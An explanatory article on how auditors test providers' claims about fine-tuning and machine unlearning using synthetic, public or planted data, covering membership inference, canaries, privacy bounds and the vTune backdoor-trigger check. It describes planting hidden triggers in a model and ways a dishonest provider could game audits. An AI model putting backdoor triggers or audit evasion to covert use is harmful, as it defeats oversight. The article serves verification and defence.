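# Testing whether fine-tuning and unlearning did what was declared, without using sensitive data

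## What does an auditor check after a model has been fine-tuned or made to unlearn?

A machine-learning model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Companies use it to teach a model a task, a house style or a set of corrected facts. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data, such as the records of a person who has requested deletion under European data protection law. The provider, which is the organisation that trains, changes and serves the model, normally declares what the change achieved. An auditor, who may work inside or outside the provider, tests whether the declaration is true.

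Auditors often cannot use the sensitive records themselves as test material. If the records are medical notes or account details, copying them to an outside tester or entering them into the model again spreads data that the provider promised to protect. Auditors therefore use stand-in data, which may be synthetic, public or planted records. Most of the methods come from research on unlearning. The literature on auditing fine-tuning is much smaller, though it uses much of the same vocabulary.

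### Exact and approximate unlearning

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can delete a training example from a model the way they would delete a row from a database, because a single example can't be isolated in the weights. A provider can, however, delete the example from the training data and train a new model on the rest. This is called exact unlearning, and the new model never trains on the deleted example, so the example cannot have affected its weights.

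Retraining a large model for every deletion request is too expensive. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a cheaper method that splits the training data into separate shards, trains a small model on each and combines their outputs. A deletion then means retraining only one small model. But the provider has to set this up before the first training run, so it doesn't help with models that already exist.

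Approximate unlearning adjusts the model's existing weights. The provider may train the model to do worse on the unwanted data, train it on that data with wrong labels, or continue training it on everything else. Some approximate methods come with a proof that the result is close to a retrained model, though most of these proofs assume a model that is mathematically simpler than a deep neural network. The other methods are heuristic, so only testing can show whether they worked.

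The tests need three datasets. The forget set is the training data whose influence the provider wants to remove. The retain set is the training data whose influence should stay, usually everything else. The held-out set is data of the same kind that the model never trained on, and it shows how the model treats new material. For an image classifier that has unlearned pictures from certain classes, *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (Alon and Dar, 2025) compares those pictures only with unseen pictures from the same classes. Otherwise, a difference might mean only that some classes are harder than others. For a fine-tuned model, the auditor needs fresh examples of the new task and questions that the model answered correctly before the change.

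### What exactly did the provider declare?

Claims about a changed model fall into four kinds:

- Knowledge kept: the model has learned its new task and can still do what it did before.
- Corrections that last: the model gives the right answer in place of a wrong one, and goes on giving it when a user rewords the question or the provider trains the model further.
- Data forgotten: the model behaves as if the forget set had never been part of its training.
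- Privacy preserved: people who query the model cannot learn from it whose records it trained on, or what was in them.

A declared goal is a claim of this sort in a form that a test can contradict. Announcements are usually vaguer. Take "we removed the customer's records", which could mean any of the following:

1. No training step that led to the current weights used the records.
2. On those records, the model's predictions match the predictions of a reference model, meaning a model trained without them.
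3. When a user asks for the customer's phone number, in any of a stated list of wordings and languages, the model does not give it.
4. A person who can query the model cannot tell the customer's records from similar records that it never trained on.
5. Answers about other customers are as accurate as they were.

One of these can be true while another is false. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal (taking away the influence of training data) from suppression (stopping certain outputs). A provider that puts a filter in front of an unchanged model suppresses the phone number without removing the influence of the training data. Conversely, a model retrained without the customer's records may still produce the number because it has learned patterns from other phone numbers. If a user supplies an address and an age, the model may also infer something about the customer's health from the records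 of similar people. Neither outcome shows that the provider skipped the retraining.

*The Erasure Illusion* (2025) distinguishes data-level from knowledge-level unlearning. After data-level unlearning, which suits privacy, the model should look as if it had not trained on the exact records. After knowledge-level unlearning, which suits copyright and safety, it should lose everything that anyone could derive from them. Researchers built many evaluation methods for data-level unlearning but use them to judge knowledge-level unlearning.

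The phone-number statement lists wordings and languages because a model can pass a forgetting test in one language and fail it in another. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, made the language model Llama 3 unlearn invented facts in English. It then passed a standard forgetting test in English, Spanish and Italian, but failed it in Hindi written in its own script. A provider that had tested only in English could have declared in good faith that the unlearning had worked.

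### The goal decides which score is good

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* that how high a model's error on the forget set should be depends on why the provider wants the data gone. If the data taught the model a bias, the error should be as high as possible. If the aim is privacy, the error should be only as high as that of a model retrained without the data, because an unusually high error on a record can reveal that someone deleted it.

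Alon and Dar turn the two goals into formulas. Their privacy score uses loss, a number that grows as the model's predicted probabilities fit the correct answer less well:

privacy score = | loss on the forget set − loss on unseen data from the same classes |

Ideally, there is zero difference between the model's loss on the removed records and its loss on similar records it never saw. If the loss on the removed records is too low, the model still fits them suspiciously well. If it is too high, it reveals that the provider removed them. As a check, the auditor runs membership inference, a test that guesses from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. The best result for the provider is an accuracy of 0.5, the same as random guessing.

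For bias removal, the score is the error on the forget set, meaning the share of its examples for which the model no longer predicts the label they came with, and a higher score is better. Suppose a classifier gets 20% of unseen pictures wrong and, after unlearning, also gets 20% of the forget set wrong. This looks about right if the goal is privacy. But if the provider wanted the model to stop using those pictures' labels, the change has largely failed, because the model still predicts 80% of them.

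Both goals compete with ordinary accuracy. To choose the settings of an unlearning method, Alon and Dar minimise

(1 − λ) × goal score + λ × loss of accuracy

where the goal score is the privacy gap or, for bias removal, the forget-set error with a minus sign. The loss of accuracy is the rise in error on separate validation data compared with the original model, and it counts as zero if the error fell. The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and a low value favours the goal over accuracy. A provider that declares only the goal has left out half of this bargain, so an auditor should ask how much accuracy it was prepared to lose.

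The experiments covered more than 64,000 unlearning runs on image classifiers of different widths. One of the five methods used only the retain set, and it did badly at removing bias from wide networks, which had fitted the biased examples perfectly. Some narrow networks scored well on privacy after unlearning, but they had also scored well before it because they had never memorised much. An auditor who sees only the final score could wrongly credit the unlearning.

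Checking the privacy goal also requires a reference point, but retraining a model to get one is what unlearning is meant to avoid. Kurmanji and colleagues offer a substitute that requires less computation. They train the model to forget as much as possible, saving a copy after each pass, and measure the final model's error on held-out data resembling the forget set. They then select the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. Because the substitute is an estimate, an auditor should treat a match with it as weaker evidence than a match with a retrained model.

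### Answers, weights and records of the process

Xue and colleagues sort methods for verifying unlearning by the evidence they use. Behavioural evidence comes from the model's responses to queries. An auditor sends probes, which are queries that each test one declared goal, and checks the responses for accuracy, signs of membership in the training data, or traces of canaries. Canaries are invented records planted in the training data for this purpose. Parametric evidence comes from the model's weights. The auditor either measures their distance from the weights of a reference model or relies on a proof that the unlearning method keeps that distance small.

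The survey also counts training logs and cryptographic proofs as parametric evidence, but they are better treated separately as process evidence, because they concern what the provider did rather than what the finished model is like. In one scheme, the provider records the weights, the data and the update rule at every training step. The auditor then checks that rerunning a step from its recorded starting point gives the recorded result, within a small tolerance, and that no step used anything from the forget set. Logs without cryptographic protection can be forged. Cryptographic versions let the auditor confirm the computation without repeating it, but they require a lot of computing power.

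Behavioural tests need the fewest resources, and many require only query access. But they offer no formal guarantee, and their results vary with the model's architecture, its settings and the choice of questions. Xue and colleagues cite work in which a model passed one verification criterion and failed another.

The distance between two models' weights is an unreliable measure of whether data influenced a model. Kurmanji and colleagues relay two objections from earlier research. Training on two datasets with no records in common can produce almost the same weights, so closeness to a retrained model does not prove that the data had no influence. Retraining with slightly different settings can also produce very different weights, so distance does not prove that the data had an influence. A claim that no training step used the records calls for evidence about the training process, while a claim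 that the model does not give out a phone number can only be checked by testing the model's behaviour.

### What an auditor may be given

Which of these checks an auditor can run depends on what the provider hands over.

| The auditor has | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Text answers only | Counting correct, incorrect and leaked answers |
| Word probabilities | Measuring loss on each record, and finding answers too rare to turn up by chance |
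| The model before the change | Measuring how far the score of each record moved |
| A reference model | Checking whether the scores moved to the right place |
| The training and unlearning procedures | Repeating the whole change on other data |

Word probabilities can reveal a leak that an auditor would probably miss by reading the model's replies. Suppose a model gives a customer's phone number once in 100,000 replies. An auditor who collects 1,000 replies has about a 1% chance of seeing it. With word probabilities, the auditor can calculate how likely the model is to produce that number without waiting for it to appear. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes the general point that probabilities allow direct estimates where text alone requires repeated sampling.

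Policy documents use coarser labels. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, grey-box access adds partial information such as probabilities, and white-box access adds the weights and internal activity. Training data, logs and permission to fine-tune the model are classed separately as "outside-the-box" access. External auditors often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

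Anyone who holds both the original and the unlearned model can compare the probabilities they assign to an answer. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, take each word of the answer and subtract its log-probability under the unlearned model from its log-probability under the original. If the probability of a word fell from 0.8 to 0.01, the gap is about 4.4. They average the gaps over the answer and measure how well the averages separate the forget set from the retain set. They call this separation auditability, and the provider computes it, since outsiders rarely hold both models. In the paper's tests of eleven unlearning methods on facts about fictitious authors, none did well on auditability, forgetting, retention and resistance to membership leakage all at once. A wide gap between the two sets is evidence that the provider changed how the model treats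 the forget-set records in particular, but it does not show that the information is beyond recovery.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) varied an auditor's access, number of queries and computing power together. For estimating a classifier's bias between two groups, queries and computing power mattered more than access. Access was decisive for catching a developer that answered the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Neither task is an unlearning audit, so the results apply only loosely here, but the second resembles an audit in which the auditor does not trust the provider's answers.

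### How close is close enough?

"Behaves as if it had never seen the data" needs a number. The usual one borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about individual records. Training is random (it may start from random weights, shuffle the data and add noise), so the definition compares two procedures, each of which could produce many different models. Let X be the model that comes out of training on everything and then unlearning. Let Y be the model that comes out of a reference procedure that uses only the retain set. As Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, state it, X and Y are (ε,δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

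Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ

Pr[Y ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[X ∈ S] + δ

An auditor can read S as the set of all models that the auditor's test flags as still containing the records. Smaller values of ε and δ make the two procedures harder to tell apart. An unlearning method is certified if both inequalities hold for every forget set.

Suppose a test wrongly flags 5% of the models that never used the records. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it can flag at most 1.105 × 5% + 1%, or about 6.5%, of the unlearned models, so it is nearly useless for telling the two groups apart. With ε = 3, the multiplier is about 20 and the first inequality no longer restricts anything. The second inequality, applied to the models that the test does not flag, still caps the share of unlearned models flagged at about 95%, but that allows a test that is right nearly all the time.

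An auditor who can run the provider's procedures can test such a guarantee. Sarmasarkar and colleagues repeatedly train a model on a random half of a pool of data batches, unlearn that half, and then guess from the resulting model which batches were used. If the guesses beat chance by enough, they establish a lower bound on ε. The auditor chooses the data, so the test needs no sensitive records, and they used public images and Shakespeare. Methods with proven guarantees gave very small lower bounds. For heuristic methods the bounds often exceeded 50 or 60, and at ε = 50 the multiplier is above 10²¹, which permits practically anything. A high bound refutes a claim of strong unlearning, but a low bound doesn't confirm one, because a stronger test might have produced a higher bound.

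The same inequalities limit what any inspection can detect. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) treats each inspection as a statistical test and finds that even the most powerful test misses a non-compliant provider with a probability proportional to e^−ε. The smaller ε is, the more inspections an auditor needs to make a miss unlikely.

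## What data can replace the sensitive records in a test?

An auditor who cannot use the sensitive records can test either the provider's procedure or the delivered model. Testing the procedure means running all of it, including training and deletion, on public or invented data. The auditor can test the delivered model by querying it about planted or harmless records.

### Testing the procedure or testing the model

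*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that tested unlearning methods. The organisers fine-tuned two language models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights, until both had memorised a collection of documents. Teams developed their methods on the public part of the collection and submitted their code, which the organisers ran on forget and retain sets the teams had not seen. The organisers did not accept finished models, because a team holding the private sets could have trained a new model on the retain set alone and scored well without unlearning anything. An auditor has the same reason to ask a provider for its code rather than a finished model.

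An auditor who supplies the data knows everything the model was supposed to learn and forget, can train a reference model, and can repeat the test on fresh data. But the test evaluates only the procedure, so it can't show that the provider ran the same procedure on the real records, or that settings that suit the stand-in data also suit the real model. When the organisers tried standard methods with the same settings on two models, the methods removed too much from the larger model and too little from the smaller one. An auditor should therefore use the model size and settings that the provider used on the real data.

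Querying the delivered model avoids this problem. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding canaries to the training run that produces the deployed model, so that the audit measures that model without training a second one. The canaries have to be added before training, so the method can't be used on a model that already exists. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) develops better canaries for these one-run audits, but reports that the audits still perform worse than those that train many models.

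If the canaries have disappeared after unlearning, we can infer that the real records were deleted too only if the provider handled both in the same way, which a dishonest provider may not have done. Harmless questions about public facts are easier to prepare, but they test only whether the change damaged other knowledge.

### Invented people and public text

Much unlearning research uses invented people. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors, 4,000 in total. A researcher fine-tunes a model on all the pairs, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). The remaining authors form the retain set. Questions about real authors and general facts test whether unlearning also damaged the model's other knowledge. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026)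 still used the benchmark in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, comparing six unlearning methods on the same three splits.

The invented authors stand in for private individuals, such as someone mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. Maini and colleagues expect most deletion requests to come from such people, and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to forget a former president. Because the authors are fictitious, the model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data. Researchers can also train a reference model that never saw the forgotten authors, which they need to compute Forget Quality, TOFU's main score.

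Making up 200 different people was difficult. In a first batch of 50, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years between 1970 and 1980, often chose August as the birth month, and filled their book titles with words like "tides" and "shadows". The researchers then set each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance and took title words from real books. Variety matters in an audit because a model can guess facts about people who are alike. If most of the invented authors were born in 1975, a model that has forgotten one of them may still give her correct birth year.

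The SemEval organisers created synthetic biographies to provide personal details that look real but belong to nobody. The US social security numbers come from a range that the authorities do not issue, and the home addresses combine a street from one state with a city and postcode from another. The collection also includes invented short stories and real Wikipedia biographies. The organisers asked the model to continue each document and to answer questions about it, since a model may fail at one task and succeed at the other.

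Public text such as the Wikipedia biographies is realistic and easy to obtain, but the same information usually appears elsewhere. Ramakrishna and colleagues give the example of a model that has lost all influence of the Harry Potter books but could still know the plot from encyclopedia articles and social media posts. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that unlearning failed. Public text is better suited to testing whether a model kept its knowledge.

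Public text can still serve in a membership test if the auditor has similar text that the model never saw. Such tests usually report the AUC. Take one record from the training data and one from outside it at random: the AUC is the chance that the test gives the training record the higher membership score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In the competition, the organisers compared forgotten Wikipedia biographies with unseen ones and scored each model as

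membership score = 1 − 2 × | AUC − 0.5 |

The team that came second on the larger model scored 0.944 out of 1 for forgetting, but only 0.048 on membership. The membership test's AUC must have been close to 0 or 1, and either way the test could pick out the forgotten biographies almost perfectly.

### Text planted at known frequencies

TOFU and the SemEval collection enter the model through fine-tuning, but sensitive data often enters earlier, during pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) studied this case by training models from scratch. Each standard model has a counterpart trained on the same English web text with extra passages inserted, including book extracts, court cases and biographies of invented people. Each passage appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. The researchers first removed 7,540 web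 documents that matched the passages, to keep these counts accurate. Because the standard model was trained without the inserted passages, it serves as a ready-made reference model.

They also used the suite to test unlearning. They took the passages that appeared 256 times, tried to remove half of them with each of three methods, and checked what happened to the other half. None of the methods brought the targeted half down to the level of the standard model while leaving everything else intact. All three damaged the half that should have stayed, which was the same kind of text. An auditor who tested only unrelated general knowledge could have missed much of that damage.

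Canaries are a smaller version of the same idea. *ContextLeak* (2025), which audits private examples placed in a model's prompt, uses strings of random characters, rare words, and false statements such as "the sun rises in the west". All three are easy to recognise later, but none looks much like a real sensitive record, such as a customer's email.

*The Canary's Echo* (2025), however, found that membership tests on a model worked better when the canary's text was less predictable. An audit meant to find the worst case should therefore include strange records, but one meant to reassure ordinary customers is more convincing if its canaries resemble their data. Mitchell and colleagues add that very strange text can be too hard to learn for fine-tuning methods that train only a small add-on to the model, in which case the test would understate the risk.

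Their compromise is to have a language model write the canaries at a high temperature, a setting that makes it pick less likely words. The text remains mostly grammatical but is unusual enough to leave a trace. The auditor needs to know only the general format of the private data, such as "business emails", and can read and repeat the canaries freely. In their experiments on a collection of company emails, they planted 3,000 canaries and kept back another 3,000 from the same generator. Each canary c gets the score

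s(c) = log Pr(c | fine-tuned model) − log Pr(c | model before fine-tuning)

The subtraction corrects for text that was probable to begin with. If the planted canaries score clearly higher than the ones kept back, the model has retained traces of them.

### When does a result carry over to the real records?

The stand-ins must resemble the real records in rarity and form. They must also have gone through the same training and deletion, and have appeared in the training data about as often. The Hubble models show how much frequency alone can matter. The table gives the AUC of a simple loss-based membership test on the planted biographies in the 8-billion-weight model trained on the larger corpus. The last column expresses the AUC in terms of 100 random pairs, each with one planted and one unplanted biography.

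| Copies in the training data | AUC | Pairs in which the planted biography scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 | about 54 |
| 4 | 0.652 | about 65 |
| 16 | 0.897 | about 90 |
| 64 | 1.0 | all 100 |

Suppose a provider trains such a model on customer records that each appear once, and plants each canary biography 64 times to make it easy to find. Before any unlearning, the auditor gets every canary pair right. For a biography seen once, the test gets only about 54 of 100 pairs right, and chance alone would give 50, plus or minus about 5. The canary result therefore doesn't show that outsiders can identify the customers.

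The provider then unlearns the canaries and customer records together, and the AUC for the canaries falls to 0.5. This is good evidence that the method can weaken a strong memory. But the same test can't show whether unlearning changed anything for the customer records, because there was almost nothing to detect beforehand. The method may even have revealed that those records were deleted, because an update strong enough to erase 64 copies of a canary could push the loss on a record seen once above that of unseen records.

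Canaries can also understate the risk. If a customer's complaint appears in 16 of the company's email threads, a canary planted once would make that customer look much safer than they are. An auditor should plant canaries at several frequencies and ask the provider how often the real records occur, counting near-copies. Mitchell and colleagues point out that repeating a canary is also a legitimate way to model secrets that several people share.

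Memorisation also depends on when the model sees the text. When Wei and colleagues inserted the passages only in the first quarter of pretraining, the final model had not memorised them, whereas a model that saw them only in the last quarter memorised more than usual. Canaries that a provider adds at the end of training would therefore overstate the risk to records from the beginning. A model trained on five times as much text, with the same number of copies, memorised less.

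Form is harder to match. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned models to rewrite informal emails, with a four-digit code at the end of each canary. They ranked the correct code among all 10,000 possible codes by the probability that the model gave it, and computed

exposure = log₂(10,000) − log₂(rank)

A code in first place has an exposure of about 13.3, and a code in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1. When the original email contained the code, the model learned to copy it and could not recall it once the researchers removed it, even after many repetitions. When they hid the code in the original email, the model had to produce it from the rest of the text, and recall could become reliable. Both canaries contain the same secret but led to different results, so an auditor has to know where the secret appears in the real training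 examples.

The canaries can also affect one another. In one experiment, canaries that appeared twice were clearly detectable when the training data also held canaries with up to 64 copies, but the signal disappeared when every canary appeared only twice. Wei and colleagues found very little interference when they compared models that contained only book passages, only personal data or only test questions with a model that contained all three. Their result doesn't rule out interference between similar records with different numbers of copies. Schwarzschild and colleagues advise auditors to vary the timing, the form and the set of canaries before extending a conclusion to other records.

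### Held-out records must come from the same source

A membership test compares training records with held-out records. If the two groups differ in any other respect, the test can succeed by detecting that difference. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on notes from 2024 and the auditor uses notes from 2026 as the held-out set. The later notes mention new drugs and new forms. The test may then separate the groups by these mentions alone, without detecting which notes the model was trained on.

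WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and articles from after 2023 as unseen. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers trained a simple classifier on the words in these articles, without access to any language model. It identified 94.7% of the supposed training articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, far better than the best published membership test on that benchmark. An auditor can run the same check on any pair of datasets, and a pair is unsuitable for the test if a classifier can separate them without using the model.

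Removing duplicates can accidentally make the training data differ from the held-out set. Suppose a rare document exists in two copies. If both land in the training data, the usual clean-up deletes one, but if both land in the held-out set, both survive, because the clean-up compares held-out documents only with the training data. Wang and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it at random.

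For models that already exist, testers can use a copy saved partway through training. Developers shuffle the data before training, so the examples before and after that point come from the same source, and the saved copy was not trained on the later ones. On this split, word-based classifiers scored an AUC of about 0.5, which is chance level, as they should. Six published membership tests also scored about 0.5 on models with up to 2.8 billion weights. The method requires saved copies and the exact order of the training data, which few outside auditors can get.

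*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched the two groups directly, on text quality, date and wording, for a family of models whose training data is public. The best of 18 membership tests reached an AUC of 0.68. Replacing the matched training texts with randomly chosen ones changed AUCs by up to 0.42, in unpredictable directions. On one collection of mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC of a plain loss-based test by 0.29 but lowered it by 0.31 for a test that adjusts for how well the text compresses. An auditor therefore can't correct for a mismatch by assuming that it always exaggerates the leak.

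Even with matched groups, texts from purpose-built collections of maths problems were far easier to detect than ordinary web text, and the number of copies did not explain the gap. Maths exercises would therefore be a poor substitute for customers' letters in a provider's test.

*Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026), a review of more than 50 publications, found that researchers still commonly assemble their comparison data after the model has been trained. It warns that mismatched groups inflate the scores.

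For a new fine-tuning run, the provider can remove duplicate records, then set aside a random share of the rest for testing and never train on it. These records are as sensitive as the others, though, so an outside auditor may not be allowed to see them.

### Can a language model write the held-out set?

Replacing sensitive records with similar ones written by a language model can make a membership test give wrong results. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (Naseh and Mireshghallah, 2025) reports membership tests on the model GPT-Neo. A loss-based test had an AUC of 0.66 when the unseen texts were human-written Wikipedia text. When continuations written by the model Llama 3.1 replaced those texts, the AUC fell to 0.20, which means the test usually rated the synthetic texts as more likely to be training data than the real training data.

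Language models generate text to which language models assign high probability, and therefore a low loss, which the membership test treats as a sign of training. This could hide a leak in an unlearning audit. The records that were supposed to be unlearned would have a higher loss than the synthetic comparison texts even if the model still retained them, so an auditor who looked only for an unusually low loss would pass the model.

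One test, which adjusts for compression, stayed above 0.5, and Naseh and Mireshghallah suggest that it is more robust. In their results, though, its AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.96 when text from Llama 2 was used as the unseen group, although neither the model nor the training records had changed. The increase must come from the replacement text, so this test also seems to respond to machine writing, but in the opposite direction. Koike, Dugan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks*, prove that the same measure is optimal, given enough data, for detecting both training records and machine-written text. A better membership test is therefore unlikely to remove the confusion between the two.

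*Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) trains a text generator on part of the documents in question, to bring the synthetic held-out set closer to the real one, and then applies a calibration step to account for the remaining difference. This is more careful than using a general-purpose model, but the verdict depends on how well the calibration works. Using synthetic text on both sides is safer. If one generator writes all the canaries and a random draw decides which ones enter the training data, both groups are equally artificial, and only training can have made them different.

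### Unlearning with surrogate data

Providers sometimes lack the original data too, because they have deleted it or because another company trained the model. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how a provider can still unlearn with a guarantee. The method requires the records that are to be forgotten and a surrogate dataset, meaning other data with statistics similar to the original's. The provider uses the surrogate in place of the retain set when unlearning, so for an auditor the surrogate is part of the provider's claim.

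The method has three steps. The provider first uses the surrogate to estimate the curvature of the loss, which describes how quickly the loss changes direction as the weights move. From this and the forget set, it calculates a single correction that moves the weights towards those of a retrained model. Finally, it adds random noise to the weights to hide the remaining error. The noise has standard deviation

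σ = (Δ / ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

where Δ is an upper limit on the distance between the corrected weights and the retrained ones, and ε and δ are the numbers in the (ε,δ)-indistinguishability guarantee. If the surrogate is as large as the original dataset, the limit has the form

Δ = a + b × TV

The term a covers the error that a single correction would leave even with the original data, and b grows with the number of records to be forgotten. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the source of the original data and the source of the surrogate give to the same event. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common, so a worse surrogate requires more noise.

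The provider would need the original data to calculate TV exactly, so Basaran and colleagues estimate an upper limit for it. They compare the trained model with a second model trained on the surrogate, and they generate artificial inputs from the first model. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee is weaker than declared. In an invented example, a = 0.01, b = 0.5, and the provider estimates TV at 0.1 when it is really 0.3. The provider then calculates Δ = 0.06 instead of the correct 0.16. If it adds enough noise for ε = 0.3 based on that figure, the proof supports only the weaker guarantee of ε = 0.8.

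The proof also assumes a loss function with a simple bowl shape, which deep networks generally do not have. The main experiments used linear classifiers on image data, and the researchers tuned the constants in the formula for each experiment. They acknowledge that this may make the certificates approximate. The results were close to those of retraining. On the most uneven split of the image collection CIFAR-10, the unlearned model classified 75.8% of the forgotten images correctly and the retrained model 76.0%. This agreement is encouraging but does not confirm the value of ε. An auditor should ask how the provider obtained the distance and recalculate the noise with a less favourable figure.

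*Synthetic Forgetting Without Access* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an unlearning method that does not need the forget set. The method generates artificial images on which the model has a high loss for the class to be forgotten, and then fine-tunes the model on them. It uses only 5% of the original data to restore the model's other abilities. It removes whole classes, so it would not help a provider that has to delete one customer's photographs and keep everyone else's.

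## Did the model learn what was declared and keep what it knew?

A claim that a model has learned its new task and kept its old abilities is about how the model changed, so the auditor has to test both the old and new versions.

### Testing a claimed gain

The basic test gives the original and fine-tuned models the same held-out task questions. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to sort customers' letters by topic and declares that accuracy rose from 70% to 85%. The auditor writes 400 new letters and gives them to both models. The new model correctly sorts 80 letters that the old one got wrong, but missorts 20 that the old one got right. The net gain is 60 letters, or 15 percentage points, as declared. But if most of the 20 newly missorted letters are complaints about one product, the company may not want the new model. An auditor who compared only the two percentages would have missed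 this.

To show that its model understands the facts, a provider has to ask questions that weren't in the training data, because a model that had merely memorised the sentences would score just as well on the training questions. Maini and colleagues checked that their models had learned about the invented authors by scoring the answers with ROUGE-L recall, the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear, in the same order, in the model's answer. Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, scored 0.36 before fine-tuning and 0.98 afterwards. These scores were for questions the model had trained on, which was fine because Maini and colleagues only needed a model that contained the information.

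ROUGE-L also counts matching words that carry no knowledge. Because the authors are invented, the score of 0.36 before fine-tuning must come from names in the questions, common phrases and lucky guesses. For example, one correct answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that wrote "Romance" instead of "Historical Fiction" would still match eight of the ten words and score 0.8.

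If the provider taught a skill, the auditor can use new problems of the same kind. If it taught facts, new facts are no use, because the model had no chance to learn them. The auditor instead asks about the same facts in other ways. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, use three kinds of question to test whether a model has forgotten something, and the same kinds can test whether it has learned something. Suppose a shop teaches a model that customers can return shoes within 45 days:

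- A direct question asks how long customers have to return shoes.
- A reverse question gives the answer and asks which products customers can return within 45 days.
- An indirect question requires some reasoning: a customer bought boots on 1 March, so can she still return them on 10 April?

If the model answers correctly only when the question uses the trained wording, it has memorised a sentence. If it handles rewordings of the direct question but not the indirect one, it can state the policy but not apply it, and staff who rely on it will get wrong answers. Peleg and colleagues had one language model write the rewordings for training and another write those for testing, so that the model being tested could not do well just by learning one writer's style.

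A gain on new questions can overstate what the model learned. The original model may already have known how to sort the letters by topic but used the wrong topic names. An auditor can check this by putting a few worked examples in the original model's prompt. If that closes most of the gap with the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning mainly taught the model a format.

### Did the provider train on the customer's data?

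A customer who pays for fine-tuning may have a more basic worry, which is that the provider returned the original model unchanged. Task scores may not settle this, because the original model may already have been good at the task. Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring*, proposed a test called vTune, which works as follows:

1. The customer copies a small number of training examples, about 0.5% of the dataset in most of the experiments. To each copy the customer adds a secret phrase, the trigger, at the end of the question and another, the signature, at the start of the answer.
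2. A language model writes both phrases to suit the topic of the dataset, so that they do not stand out. It makes the signature long enough to be very hard to guess.
3. The provider fine-tunes the model on the original examples and the altered copies together.
4. The customer sends about ten questions that end with the trigger and counts the answers that begin with the signature.

A model trained on the altered copies will have learned to answer the trigger with the signature. A provider that skipped the training would have to guess the signature. The test's p-value is meant to be the chance of passing by such a guess. If p is the probability of the most likely signature that the language model could have written, N the number of triggered questions and m the number of signatures required to pass, then

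p-value = the sum, for k from m to N, of C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of N. Suppose p is one in ten billion, N is 50 and m is 5. The p-value is then about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the published values range from about 10⁻³³ to 10⁻⁴⁵.

These values are too small, because the formula treats the questions as independent. Every altered copy has the same signature, so a provider that guessed it once would be right every time. The chance of passing by guessing is therefore about p, or one in ten billion in the example. This p is itself an estimate, the probability of the likeliest of 1,600 generated sequences, so the true value may be higher, but it would have to be much higher to change the verdict.

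Zhang and colleagues tested Gemma and Llama 2 models with 2 to 13 billion weights on seven datasets, including recipes, medical exam questions and computer code. A model passed if at least 10% of the triggered questions produced the signature. On most datasets more than 90% did, and the lowest rate was 36%, for Llama 2 on summaries of Japanese news. Task performance was generally about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. The team also paid OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights outsiders cannot see, and every triggered question produced the signature. *vTune* (Zhang, Potti and Goldblum, 2024), a workshop version of the work, puts the typical cost at $1 to $3.

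The test is weaker against a provider that does only part of the work. For a dataset of 10,000 examples with 50 altered copies, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a provider would have to train on about 51% of the data for an even chance of including half of the copies. But the provider may not need half, because all the copies teach the same trigger and signature. In one of their experiments, five copies were enough for the model to produce the signature every time, and a random tenth of the data would contain five on average. Planting fewer copies would make this shortcut harder, but with one or two copies the model did not learn the signature at all, so an honest provider would have failed the test.

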